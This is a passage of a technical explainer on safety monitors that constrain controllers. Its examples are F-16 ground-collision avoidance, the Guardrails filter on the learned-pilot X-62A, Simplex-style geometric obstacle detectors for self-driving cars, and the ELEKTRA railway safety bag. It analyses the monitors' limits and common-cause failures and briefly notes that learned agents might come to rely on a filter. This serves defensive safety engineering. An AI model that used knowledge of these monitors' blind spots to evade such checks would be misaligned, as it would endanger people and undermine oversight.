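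Some failures are too large for any buffer to cover. For example, if the navigation unit wrongly reported that the aircraft was upside down, a recovery could roll it the wrong way and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS must therefore not start a recovery if a supporting subsystem has failed. It detects such failures through what its designers call integrity management, which relies on simple software checks, such as whether each component still sends its regular "heartbeat" signal.

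This follows from "do no harm", and it makes sense with a capable pilot in the cockpit. But the pilot loses the protection when the equipment it depends on fails, which may be when they need it most.

### The record since 2014

Engineers tested automatic collision avoidance for 22 years on an experimental F-16, flying more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots. According to Skoog, the system saved the test aircraft in 1995.

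The US Air Force began fielding Auto GCAS on newer F-16s in the autumn of 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier AFRL count. The F-35 received the technology in 2019.

Hobbs and colleagues describe one of these cases. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned "altitude, altitude" and then "pull up", while the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

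Counting an event as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is easy in this case, but it may be harder where a pilot was awake and perhaps about to react. AFRL also states that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by controlled flight into terrain. A count of saves alone can't confirm that figure, because it leaves out the crashes that still happened.

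Some of those crashes involve aircraft without the system. When Auto GCAS entered service, AFRL was still working on a version for older F-16s, which mostly belonged to the Air National Guard and the Air Force Reserve. Others can happen in situations the system excludes, such as landings and very slow flight.

A crash near Kunsan Air Base in South Korea in December 2023 illustrates Auto GCAS's dependence on navigation data. Seventh Air Force's *Navigation system failure, severe weather, spatial disorientation lead to F-16C crash* reports that the aircraft's combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather. The pilot lost the primary flight and navigation instruments and became disoriented. Auto GCAS is meant to protect disoriented pilots, but its requirements forbid a recovery without trustworthy navigation data, so it probably could not have helped, whether or not the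 pilot had it switched on. If so, this was a common-cause failure, in which the loss of the navigation unit disabled both the pilot's instruments and the monitor.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight software, including machine-learning agents that fly the aircraft. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* describes test flights in 2023 in which these agents fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The flights were part of a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft while an agent flew it. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that the aircraft manoeuvred at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing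 a crewed jet.

The most basic protection on these flights is a human safety pilot, who is aboard every test flight and can take manual control, according to New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors*. The pilot can respond to many kinds of failure that no engineer wrote a rule for. But the aircraft travels about 250 m for each second the pilot takes to notice a problem, so a person is a poor defence against a sudden dive near the ground.

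Software can enforce specific limits much faster. The most detailed published test of this on the X-62A is from September 2024, though it used a human pilot rather than a learned one. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety filter tested, called Guardrails, which is designed for both kinds of pilot. It enforced limits on the aircraft's load (0.2 to 4 g), altitude (18,700 to 22,700 feet) and position (one side of a geofence, a boundary line on the map).

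Like Auto GCAS, Guardrails repeatedly simulates a fallback manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. Here the fallback is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which leads away from the geofence without approaching the floor or the ceiling. The software finds the smallest safety margin anywhere along the simulated path, and calls it h. From this it calculates how much control to take from the pilot:

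λ = e^(−β × h), or 1 if h is zero or less

The constant β sets how sharply control shifts as the margin shrinks. The aircraft receives (1 − λ) times the pilot's command plus λ times the fallback's command. λ is almost 0 far from every limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches 1 at the edge of the safe envelope, where the fallback has full control. For example, if λ is 0.75, a nose-down pilot command of 0 g and a fallback command of 1 g for level flight combine into a command of 0.75 g.

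Auto GCAS takes over suddenly, without this kind of gradual transition. That is acceptable because it happens rarely and only in an emergency. Guardrails is meant for aircraft that fly along a limit for long periods, where repeated sudden takeovers would make the task impossible.

The Test Pilot School flew 14 test scenarios in five flights, and pilots tried to break the limits. In one scenario, the pilot rolled towards the geofence for about 25 s while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to it. In another, the pilot tried to breach the geofence and the altitude floor together over ten minutes. The aircraft never crossed the geofence or the altitude limits.

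Guardrails enforced the load limit by clamping the command, but the measured load still overshot the limit by fractions of a g. The model treated the aircraft's response to a command as a simple lag, but the real response was more complicated. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a more detailed model or lowering the limit on the command to leave room for the overshoot, and either should work.

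The gradual transition also had drawbacks. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, control shifted rapidly back and forth and the aircraft bobbed up and down. The filter also started to act rather far above the floor. A firmer takeover would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot less authority, which Singletary and colleagues considered too important to give up. In some tests the aircraft lost speed quickly because Guardrails had no limit on how steeply the aircraft could pitch.

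A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is arguably a harsher test than a learned agent that makes mistakes, and the mathematical guarantee holds for almost any source of commands. However, a learned agent can change its commands many times a second, and one trained with the filter in place might come to rely on it, as the simulated drones in the previous section did. The 2024 flights did not test either possibility.

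In April 2026, the Test Pilot School ran two further programmes on the X-62A. In the first, called HAVE HEAT, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how often a safety limit or the safety pilot intervened, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agent stayed within its limits on its own.

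The second programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, dealt with the cage more directly. According to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, a statement from the school, the programme included tests of "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous aircraft from violating limits set by their users. The statement does not specify the limits or give results. The aircraft's upgrade continues, and the next phase will add a new radar and more computing capacity.

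Learned pilots are also moving beyond this single test aircraft. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising. If the navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS can switch off because a trained pilot remains in control, but on an uncrewed aircraft this would leave the learned agent flying without a monitor, possibly on the same faulty data. Designers of an uncrewed aircraft would need a fallback that can fly without that unit, or a second source of navigation that does not fail with the first.

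## A geometric obstacle detector beside a learned one

A monitor that checks commands needs the positions of obstacles. Kuutti's cage received the gap to the lead car as a measurement, and Auto GCAS reads the height of the ground from a stored map. In a self-driving car, a neural network usually supplies the positions of other objects. If the network misses a parked lorry, the planner does not avoid it, and a monitor that relies on the network's list of objects approves the command because the lorry is not on the list. *TRIM* (2026), which presents a learned monitor for such cases, calls the failure silent because the planner receives no sign that anything is missing.

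*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reviews four fatal crashes in the United States that had public investigation reports. In three, the automated system did not detect the lorry or crash cushion ahead. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The review lists only how each system behaved, which is not necessarily what caused the crash.

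Their design, also called Perception Simplex, adds a second obstacle detector that applies geometric rules, rather than machine learning, to lidar readings. A lidar is a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The learned software, which they call the mission layer, normally drives the car. The safety layer contains the second detector and the decision logic, and brakes only if the mission layer has missed an obstacle that the car could hit. Sha, who originated the Simplex architecture, is one of the designers.

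### Finding solid objects without naming them

The second detector can be simple because avoiding a collision does not require knowing what an obstacle is. The car only has to stay out of the space the obstacle occupies, whether the obstacle is a bus or a fallen tree. The mission layer still classifies obstacles because this helps with predicting their movement and planning a comfortable route.

Height matters only for deciding whether the car fits underneath. The remaining measurements are the distance to the obstacle's nearest point and a line on the road that the car cannot cross without hitting the obstacle. The designers set a strict limit on overestimating the distance because that can cause a crash, while underestimating it wastes time.

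The detector uses an existing program called Depth Clustering. A typical lidar spins a vertical stack of lasers and produces a column of points for each direction, from the lowest beam to the highest. The program assumes that the lowest point is on the road, then calculates the slope from each point to the next one up. The slope is about 0° along a flat road and 90° up the back of a van. If the slope changes by more than a threshold, 10° in the tests, the program marks that point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle. It then discards the road points and groups the rest into objects.

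Suppose a lidar is 2 m above a flat road and its beams are 0.3° apart. One beam hits the road 20 m ahead. The next hits a box 20.5 m ahead, 6 cm above the road. The slope between these points is 7°, so the program treats the second one as road. The third beam hits the box at a height of 17 cm, directly above the second point. The slope between the second and third points is 90°, a change of 83°, so the program flags the box.

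### The smallest object it is certain to detect

This example contains the main idea of the proof in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022). If two neighbouring beams hit an upright surface, the slope goes from 0° to 90° in two steps. At least one step must be 45° or more, so any threshold below 45° will detect the surface. A single beam is also enough if the slope from the road up to the point it hits exceeds the threshold.

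Whether two beams hit an object depends on its height, its distance and the angle between the beams. Beams separated by 0.3° are 10 cm apart at 20 m and 39 cm apart at 75 m. For the 64-beam lidar in a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, Bansal and colleagues calculated that the detector would always find an upright object 50 cm tall within the sensor's range of 75 m. At 75 m the object must also be at least about 17 cm wide, or it could fit between two neighbouring columns of points.

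The proof also covers sloping objects, objects with a gap underneath, changes in the road's gradient and small measurement errors. It still needs several assumptions:

- Every beam that hits something solid within range returns a reading.
- At least one beam hits the road in front of the object. The Waymo lidar's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 m away, so closer objects need other lidars lower on the car.
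- The object's surface is steeper than the threshold. The program treats a gentler slope as road.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. The full program also groups points and filters out noise, which reduces false alarms but could in principle discard a real object.

### From detection distance to speed limit

The detector is useful only if the car can stop within the distance at which detection is certain. The stopping-distance formula, rearranged, gives the highest safe speed:

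v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's deceleration, L is the delay before braking and D is the distance available for stopping. For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues used a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s and an obstacle 75 cm high, about the height of a saloon car's rear. These values gave a limit of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h.

That speed corresponds to a stopping distance of only 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The detector may well detect the obstacle from further away, but the proof does not guarantee it. Adding beams would therefore raise the speed limit, but a longer range alone would not.

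The delay of 0.01 s looks optimistic. The safety layer took less than 8 ms on average, but the worst times for its two parts add up to 48 ms. Using 48 ms lowers the limit only slightly, to 17.4 m/s. Waiting for sensor data, which the measured times exclude, could lower it more. A lidar that delivers two scans a second could add half a second, which would cut the limit to about 14 m/s.

The deceleration is also uncertain. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the design to air taxis, where the fallback is to stop descending and hover. The control software continuously estimates how hard the aircraft can brake and sends the estimate to the safety layer. In good conditions, the aircraft can then descend faster than a fixed worst-case estimate would allow.

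### When the two detectors disagree

Whenever either detector updates its results, the decision logic looks for obstacles that the geometric detector has found and the mission layer has missed. For each one, it calculates everywhere the obstacle could be during the time the car needs to stop, given the obstacle's position, speed and maximum acceleration. If any of these areas overlaps the car's planned path, the car brakes. Otherwise, the mission layer keeps control.

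The safety layer stops braking as soon as the mission layer also detects the obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. If the mission layer's network misses the deer, the safety layer brakes, which gives the network more time to detect it. Once the network does, the safety layer stops intervening, even if the car then hits the deer. Hitting the deer might be better than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare the two.

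Perception Simplex therefore does not protect against bad planning. If the mission layer detects a lorry and drives into it anyway, the safety layer does nothing. A command check such as Kuutti's could cover this case, so the two kinds of monitor complement each other.

The collision guarantee also applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away. A pedestrian who steps into the road, or an oncoming car, may leave less room than calculated. The safety layer may still brake and reduce the impact, but it isn't guaranteed to prevent the crash.

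### Tests on recorded scans and a simulated road

Bansal and colleagues checked the geometric detector for missed obstacles on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, of which 7,565 were far enough away for the roof lidar and posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these and left 163 possible misses.

The researchers then inspected the 163 cases by hand. In 153 of them, they judged that the human-drawn label was larger than the real object or in the wrong place. In the other ten, the detector had split one vehicle into two boxes. They concluded that the detector had not missed any objects.

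This is a good result, but it does not come from 7,565 independent tests, because the same object can appear in many consecutive scans, as the split vehicle did. The researchers were also judging their own system's apparent mistakes. They counted only misses, so the test does not measure how often the detector would brake for something harmless.

The researchers tested the whole design in a simulator, with the open-source driving software Apollo as the mission layer. A car started at 5 to 40 m/s with a stopped vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead. There were 2,400 runs in three sets. In one set, the researchers deleted the stopped vehicle from the learned detector's output. In another, Apollo drove alone. In the third, the car braked at full force from the first moment, which is the best that any safety layer could do.

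Below 17.71 m/s, Perception Simplex had the same outcomes as immediate full braking. Some crashes were unavoidable, since a car at 15 m/s needs 15 m to stop and cannot avoid a vehicle 10 m ahead. Above that speed, the car crashed more often than with immediate braking, though it still stopped safely in some runs. In a separate test without deleted obstacles, the safety layer caused some extra braking for a vehicle in the next lane, with little effect on speed. That test started at only 1 m/s, so it is weak evidence about false alarms in normal driving.

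### Letting the layers cooperate

Perception Simplex can only brake, and it does not identify which lane an obstacle is in. A vehicle parked near the car's lane can therefore bring the car to a complete stop if the learned detector misses it. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such stops by sending information both ways between the layers.

The first link runs from the safety layer to the mission layer. When the planner proposes a dangerous path, the safety layer sends it the position of the missed obstacle and requests a new path. The car follows the new path if it passes the safety check and brakes otherwise. The safety argument still holds because the car only follows a path that has passed the check or brakes. However, the request must arrive early enough that the car can still brake in time if the new path also fails.

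The second link, from the mission layer to the safety layer, is riskier. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft prohibit safety software from using unverified learned outputs. They argue for an exception when the learned function and the learned obstacle detector do not feed into each other. The exception would cover lane detection, but not a module that prepares sensor data for the obstacle detector, because a fault there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer. It would also exclude modules that use the detected obstacles, such as the planner, because feeding their outputs to the safety layer would create a feedback loop that the proof does not cover.

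The safety layer uses the lane information to choose its response. It brakes as before for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane. It ignores obstacles further to the side.

The argument for trusting lane detection is that the car depends on it anyway. A car that misjudges its lane may drift into oncoming traffic whatever the safety layer does, just as a car with failed brakes cannot stop. Perception Simplex already assumed working brakes, so assuming correct lane detection seems a similar step. Under that assumption, Bansal and colleagues prove that a missed obstacle alone is no more dangerous than it was before.

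Synergistic Simplex is weaker than Perception Simplex when obstacle detection and lane detection fail together. If the network misses a stationary lorry and also misplaces the lane boundary, Perception Simplex would still brake, but Synergistic Simplex might assign the lorry to the next lane and only release the accelerator. For example, a lane error might have a 20% chance of causing a dangerous plan by itself, a missed obstacle a 50% chance, and a lane error a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer. By the paper's formulas, the chance of failure when both faults occur would then be 60% with no safety layer, 20% with Perception Simplex and 40% with Synergistic Simplex.

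Bansal and colleagues accept this in exchange for fewer needless stops, and note that neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail. That is reasonable if such double faults are rare. However, their test system, TransFuser++, is a single end-to-end network that produces both the lanes and the objects from the same camera images and lidar scans. Lane detection meets the condition because neither output feeds the other. But glare in the camera or a fault in a shared part of the network could still corrupt both, so meeting the condition does not make their errors statistically independent.

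*Machine Learning Engineer*, a job advertisement from the robotaxi company Zoox, describes a collision avoidance system that also combines the two approaches. The system runs in parallel with the main driving software and detects obstacles with both "geometric, interpretable algorithms" and deep learning.

### Fewer unnecessary stops

The researchers tested the second link in the CARLA driving simulator, in clear daylight with no other traffic. They imitated a missed obstacle by recording the network's commands on an empty road, then replaying them with an obstacle there. Each system drove ten times with the obstacle in its own lane and ten times with it in a neighbouring lane.

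| System | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane information only) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

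Both safety layers prevented every collision when the obstacle was in the car's lane. Each run ended once the car had stopped, so no car finished the route. With the obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex stopped needlessly in nine runs out of ten. Lane information reduced this to three runs, in which the lane estimate showed the obstacle slightly inside the car's own lane.

Three stops in ten is still far too many for a passenger service. The researchers deliberately placed the obstacle in a difficult position, and, as in Kuutti's tests, no vehicle followed that could hit the braking car. The tests also assumed correct lane detection, so they could not measure the extra risk from the lane link.

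TransFuser++ cannot take the position of a missed obstacle and replan, so the researchers tested this other link in nuPlan, a simulator for driving planners. The car had to pass an obstacle in its lane that the learned system had missed. It completed the route in 29 of 39 runs, because the planner sometimes began changing lanes before the car reached the point where the safety layer would brake. No test has yet combined both links in one driving system, so it isn't clear how they would interact.

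### Fog, chains and other limits

Bad weather undermines the assumption that every beam returns a reading. As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated lidar would detect objects up to 10 m away, which reduces the safe speed to about 12 m/s. In dense fog, its range would be 1 m, but its lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 m away, so the detector would have no road points to start from and could not work.

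The car therefore has to recognise bad weather and slow down, and the design leaves that to other methods. Rain and dust can also reflect a beam before it reaches anything solid, which may look like an obstacle and cause a false alarm. Even in clear air, the detector can miss glass and very dark or reflective surfaces, because they may return too little light.

Someone also has to set the size below which the car may ignore an obstacle. The air-taxi paper uses a simple, cautious rule that guarantees detection only if each side of an object spans at least two beam gaps. With beams 0.3° apart, the detector is certain to find a 75 cm object at up to 72 m, but a 10 cm object only at up to 9.5 m. With the same brakes as in the simulation, the safe speed falls from 33 m/s for the larger object to 12 m/s for the smaller one. Requiring cars to stop for brick-sized obstacles would therefore make motorway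 driving impossible with this lidar.

Thin objects are even harder to detect. If a chain 2 cm thick hangs across an entrance 50 cm above the ground, a scan with the same beams is certain to hit it only within about 4 m, and at that distance the beams of Waymo's roof lidar pass above it. A scan from farther away may happen to hit the chain, but a proof can't rely on that.

In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 driverless cars because it might let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers, according to NHTSA (2025), the US road-safety regulator. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles prone to hitting road barriers* reports that the regulator's investigation had cited 16 collisions with stationary or nearly stationary objects. A software update had already made such collisions much less likely, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).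 This suggests the sensors were detecting at least some of the barriers but the software handled the data badly. A geometric detector might have helped in those cases, but not where the beams missed the chain.

The two detectors also share hardware. Apollo and TransFuser++ both use lidar, so a dirty or misaligned sensor could affect the network and the geometric detector together. Using different software does not prevent this kind of common-cause failure. Synergistic Simplex assumes that no sensor fails. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding other types of sensor, each with its own verifiable detector. This would help most if one of them, such as radar, worked well in fog.

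Better sensors would not help the geometric detector with hazards that have no distinctive shape. A junction has the same geometry whether the light is red or green, and ice can be as flat as dry asphalt. The detector would report a clear road at a red light or on ice because there was nothing solid ahead.

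## A rule-based expert system that checks railway commands

A monitor that enforces signals needs written rules rather than geometry. Railways had such rules long before they had computers. In 1985 Alcatel Austria, Austria's main supplier of signalling equipment, began developing ELEKTRA, a system in which a rule-based program checks the commands of a conventional one.

### What an interlocking does

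ELEKTRA is an electronic interlocking, a system that controls a station or junction's signals and points (movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another). Bellini, Nesi and Zaza define an interlocking as an arrangement of signalling devices that shows a stop signal unless the route is clear and safe.

An operator requests a route, for example from an entry signal to platform 2. According to railweb.ch's *How the interlocking plant*, which describes a Swiss control centre, the interlocking first checks that no other train occupies or has reserved any track section on the route. It then sets the points, locks them so that they can't move under a train and derail it, and turns the signal green.

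Older interlockings did this with relays. Engineers knew how relays fail, so they could design circuits in which a failure never permitted anything the working system would have blocked. For example, a relay that loses power drops open, and the signal turns red. *Safety, availability and capacity of electronic interlocking* (Ricci, 1998) explains that this approach has limited use with microprocessors, because they can fail in too many combinations. Electronic interlockings therefore calculate each result more than once and compare the answers before sending a command.

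### A logic channel and a safety bag

Kantz and Koza (1995), in *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*, describe a two-channel system based on design diversity, in which engineers write two programs in different ways so that they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The logic channel turns the operator's request into commands for points and signals. The safety channel, or "safety bag", checks each command against the state of the station, and the command takes effect only if this channel approves it.

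The logic channel is the primary function and the safety bag is the monitor. The fallback is to leave the signal red. A train standing at a red signal is already in a safe state, so the safety bag, unlike Auto GCAS, does not have to calculate a recovery.

A needless refusal still carries some risk. Ricci points out that when an interlocking is out of service, people take over its work, and their mistakes can cause accidents. At the Swiss control centre, an operator who can no longer rely on the interlocking must fill out a checklist and enter a special command.

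### Production rules and forward chaining

*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) described an early prototype of the safety bag. They were building it in OPS83, a language for expert systems, and planned about 100 to 200 safety assertions written as production rules.

A production rule pairs a condition with an action to take when the condition holds. The program keeps its current facts in a working memory. It repeatedly finds the rules whose conditions match those facts, selects one, and carries out its action. The action often adds or changes a fact, which may make another rule match. This is called forward chaining because the program works from known facts towards their consequences.

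The following example is invented. A train waits at signal A, and the operator requests a route to platform 2. Another train has a locked route out of the goods yard, which crosses the first route, but it has not reached the crossing yet. The logic channel contains a programming fault: it checks that the track sections are empty but not whether another train has reserved them. It therefore commands signal A to turn green. The safety bag's working memory holds these facts:

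- The logic channel has commanded signal A to turn green for the platform route.
- The platform route uses sections 4 and 5 and needs points 7 in the straight position.
- Sections 4 and 5 are empty, and points 7 are straight and locked.
- The yard route uses section 5 and is locked for another train.

| Rule | If | Then | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two routes use the same section | Record that they conflict | Fires, because both routes use section 5 |
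| 2 | A command would open a route that conflicts with a locked route | Mark the command unsafe | Fires after rule 1 has recorded the conflict |
| 3 | A command would open a route with an occupied section | Mark the command unsafe | Does not fire |
| 4 | A command would open a route with points in the wrong position | Mark the command unsafe | Does not fire |
| 5 | A command is marked unsafe | Refuse it and report the reason | Fires, and signal A stays red |

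Rules 1, 2 and 5 fire in that order, although nobody programmed the order. Each rule adds the fact that the next one needs.

In this version, a command passes unless a rule marks it unsafe. If the report that section 5 is occupied gets lost, rule 3 does not fire and the command may pass. A stricter design approves a command only after confirming that every section is empty and all points are in position, so a lost report leads to a refusal.

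### Why only one channel uses rules

Alcatel's engineers wrote the logic channel in procedural code, in which the programmer specifies the steps and their order. This suits an interlocking, which has to move the points, wait for confirmation, lock them and only then clear the signal. Typical mistakes in such code are skipped steps, wrong branches and loops that stop one section too early.

The safety bag only has to decide whether a command is acceptable in the current situation, and a set of rules can express that without a fixed sequence of steps. Its programmers will also make mistakes, such as writing a condition that is too narrow, but these are unlikely to match the mistakes in the procedural program exactly. Two teams working in the same language would probably share more habits and tools, perhaps including a faulty compiler.

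A signalling expert can also review one rule at a time, for example by comparing rule 2 with the railway's regulations, without reading the rest of the program. It is harder to see how hundreds of rules interact. Requirements about the order of events over time are awkward to write as rules, and temporal logic suits them better.

For the safety bag, the engineers replaced OPS83 with their own rule language, PAMELA. Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988), in *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, write that most of the AI languages and tools they had examined could not handle time-critical problems efficiently. PAMELA uses an improved version of the Rete algorithm, which stores partial matches and updates only those that a changed fact affects, instead of testing every rule against every fact in each cycle. On a standard test puzzle about a monkey trying to reach bananas, the best version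 of PAMELA ran about twice as fast as OPS83.

The other problem was that a train can enter a section while the program is mid-cycle, and in most rule languages of the time an interrupt could not safely change the working memory. PAMELA queues such changes and applies them between updates, so it never matches rules against partly updated facts. It also has "demon" rules, which fire as soon as their conditions hold, even if another rule has not finished its actions. A demon could, for example, withdraw an approval as soon as a section becomes occupied.

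These features make the safety bag less simple. The interrupted rule may keep using a fact that the demon has just deleted, and the programmer has to remember to test for this. Barachini and Theuretzbacher also found that some of their optimisations speed the program up or slow it down depending on the facts in memory. One of Sha's conditions for a Simplex design is that the simple part always runs on time, and a fast average on test puzzles does not establish that. A late approval only delays a train, but reacting late to an occupied section could be dangerous.

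In 1988 Alcatel was using PAMELA to build an expert system of "hundreds of rules" for monitoring railway stations. This was probably the safety bag. If so, it may have had more than the 100 to 200 assertions planned for the prototype.

### Three computers against random faults

ELEKTRA also replicates the hardware that its two channels run on. Kantz and Koza describe "actively triplicated redundancy with on-line recovery", in which three computers do the same work at the same time and a failed one can rejoin while the others keep running.

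The details probably follow *Fehlertolerantes Datenverarbeitungssystem*, a patent application by Theuretzbacher (1987), who also worked on the safety bag. The application describes a fault-tolerant computer for uses such as railway interlockings. Each of its three computers sends its result to the other two and passes a result on only if at least two of the three results match. Every computer runs its own voting software because the failure of a single central voter would stop the whole system.

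Besides voting on content, the computers vote on the order of incoming messages before processing them, because messages can arrive in a different order at each computer. Suppose a report that a train has entered section 5 and a request for a route over that section arrive at almost the same time. Without this vote, one computer might handle the request first and grant it, while another handles the report first and refuses the request. The computers would then disagree even though neither is faulty.

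A faulty computer could also send different results to its two neighbours and so influence the vote twice. To prevent this, each computer sends every voting message both directly and through the third computer, with a code that identifies the sender. The receiver compares the two copies.

The third computer is there mainly to keep the system available. Suppose each computer is out of order 1% of the time, independently of the others. A pair that must agree needs both computers working, so it is down 2% of the time, or about 174 hours a year. A group of three that needs any two is down 0.03% of the time, or less than three hours a year. Gerstinger, Kantz and Scherrer, engineers at Thales, which later took over Alcatel's signalling business, make the same distinction between safety and availability for a newer platform. Two computers are as safe as three, because both arrangements detect disagreements.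 But with only two, the system can't determine which one is right, so it can't keep running.

Replication does not help with design faults. If the logic channel never checks reservations, all three computers calculate the same green signal, and the vote is unanimous. The safety bag can catch this fault because its program is different. But it does not improve availability, because commands need both channels and trains stop if either one fails.

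Diverse software can also protect against hardware faults. According to Gerstinger and colleagues, the newer platform can run safely on a single computer if the application exists in two diverse versions. A hardware fault will probably affect the two programs differently, so comparing their results can reveal it. The trains still stop if that computer breaks down.

### In service since 1989

The first ELEKTRA system went into operation in 1989. By 1995, about 15 were in use and more were on the way, according to Kantz and Koza. Ricci lists two Alcatel interlockings in Austria, almost certainly ELEKTRA systems, that show the growth in scale: Neumarkt, from 1989, with 34 points and 37 signals, and Salzburg, from 1996, with 156 points and 238 signals. Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002) reports the delivery of a 188-point interlocking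 to the marshalling yard at Wels. Alcatel called it the largest electronic interlocking in the country.

ELEKTRA is still in use, and Thales states that it operates in Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Switzerland. Thales' product page, *LockTrac 6111 ESTW L90*, lists the system as approved to SIL 4, the strictest integrity level. The page mentions "two different software channels" but does not specify whether one of them is still a rule-based program.

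This record shows that railways were willing to put a rule-based monitor into service and extend its use to large stations, but it is much weaker evidence about the rate of dangerous failures. Even if all 15 systems had run continuously from 1989 to 1995, they would have accumulated fewer than 800,000 hours. The target for SIL 4 is roughly one dangerous failure in a billion hours, over a thousand times longer. The number of installations also doesn't show how many dangerous commands the safety bag stopped, which would measure its value as a safety cage.

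### One wrong requirement in both channels

Different programming styles protect against mistakes in writing a program. They do not help if both teams correctly implement the same wrong requirement.

In the invented example, suppose the engineer who prepared the station's data forgot to list section 5 under the yard route. Even a correct logic channel would find no reservation on that section. Rule 1 would find no conflict, so rule 2 would not fire, and the safety bag would approve the green signal. A track sensor that wrongly reports a section as empty would also give both channels false data.

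Such errors are plausible because every station is different. Bellini and colleagues note that modern systems still depend strictly on the local track layout and on rules that vary between countries. They propose a formal model of the railway network that engineers can use to verify the layout. Ricci analysed the life of an electronic interlocking and found the highest risks in manufacture, installation, validation, acceptance and maintenance rather than in design.

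Even if the two channels share few errors, those errors can cause most of the failures. Suppose the logic channel issues a dangerous command once in 10,000 hours and the safety bag misses one dangerous command in 10,000. If the errors are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100 million hours. But if just 1% of the dangerous commands come from an error in a requirement that both channels share, one gets through about every million hours, a hundred times as often. Improving either program would barely change this figure. It would help to have separate teams derive each channel's requirements from the regulations, though both teams might still overlook the same rare case.

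### What carries over to learned components

ELEKTRA's logic channel is conventional software, so its record is not evidence that a safety bag can restrain a neural network. But the safety bag compares a command with the state of the track in the same way whether the command came from procedural code or a learned dispatcher. Engineers now put similar rule checks between language-model agents and their tools.

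With a learned dispatcher, however, more of the responsibility for safety would shift to the safety bag. In ELEKTRA, careful engineering makes dangerous commands rare before they reach the safety bag. Suppose a learned dispatcher issued 100 commands an hour and 99% were safe. The safety bag would then receive one dangerous command every hour, and it could miss only about one in a billion to meet the SIL 4 target. The safety case would depend almost entirely on the rules and their input data.

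Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that safety standards have not recommended AI techniques for safety-critical systems, partly because AI is hard to explain and analyse. They count rule-based programs as a type of AI, but that objection applies much more strongly to a neural network than to a fixed list of readable rules.

The safety bag also gets unusually reliable data from the railway. Axle counters beside the track detect whether a train is in a section, and contacts confirm the position of the points, so the safety bag doesn't need a neural network to interpret a camera image. These devices don't detect a fallen tree or a person on the line, so a driverless train would need another way to detect them. If it used a learned detector, the rules would depend on that detector, as the stop-sign rule does. *Safety Monitoring for Future Train Control Systems* argues that driverless trains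 and growing security threats will require additional supervision, and proposes a monitor in the cloud that uses a digital twin, a running computer model of the railway.

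## Temporal rules compiled into monitors for unmanned aircraft

The production rules in ELEKTRA's safety bag compare a command with the state of the station at that moment. Aircraft requirements often also involve time. For example, a new position reading must arrive within 0.2 s of the last one. Engineers can write such a requirement in a formal language and have a compiler turn it into a monitor. This is a form of runtime verification, which checks a running system against a formal specification. Runtime verification is much easier than proving that every possible run will be correct, because the monitor only has to check the run in progress.

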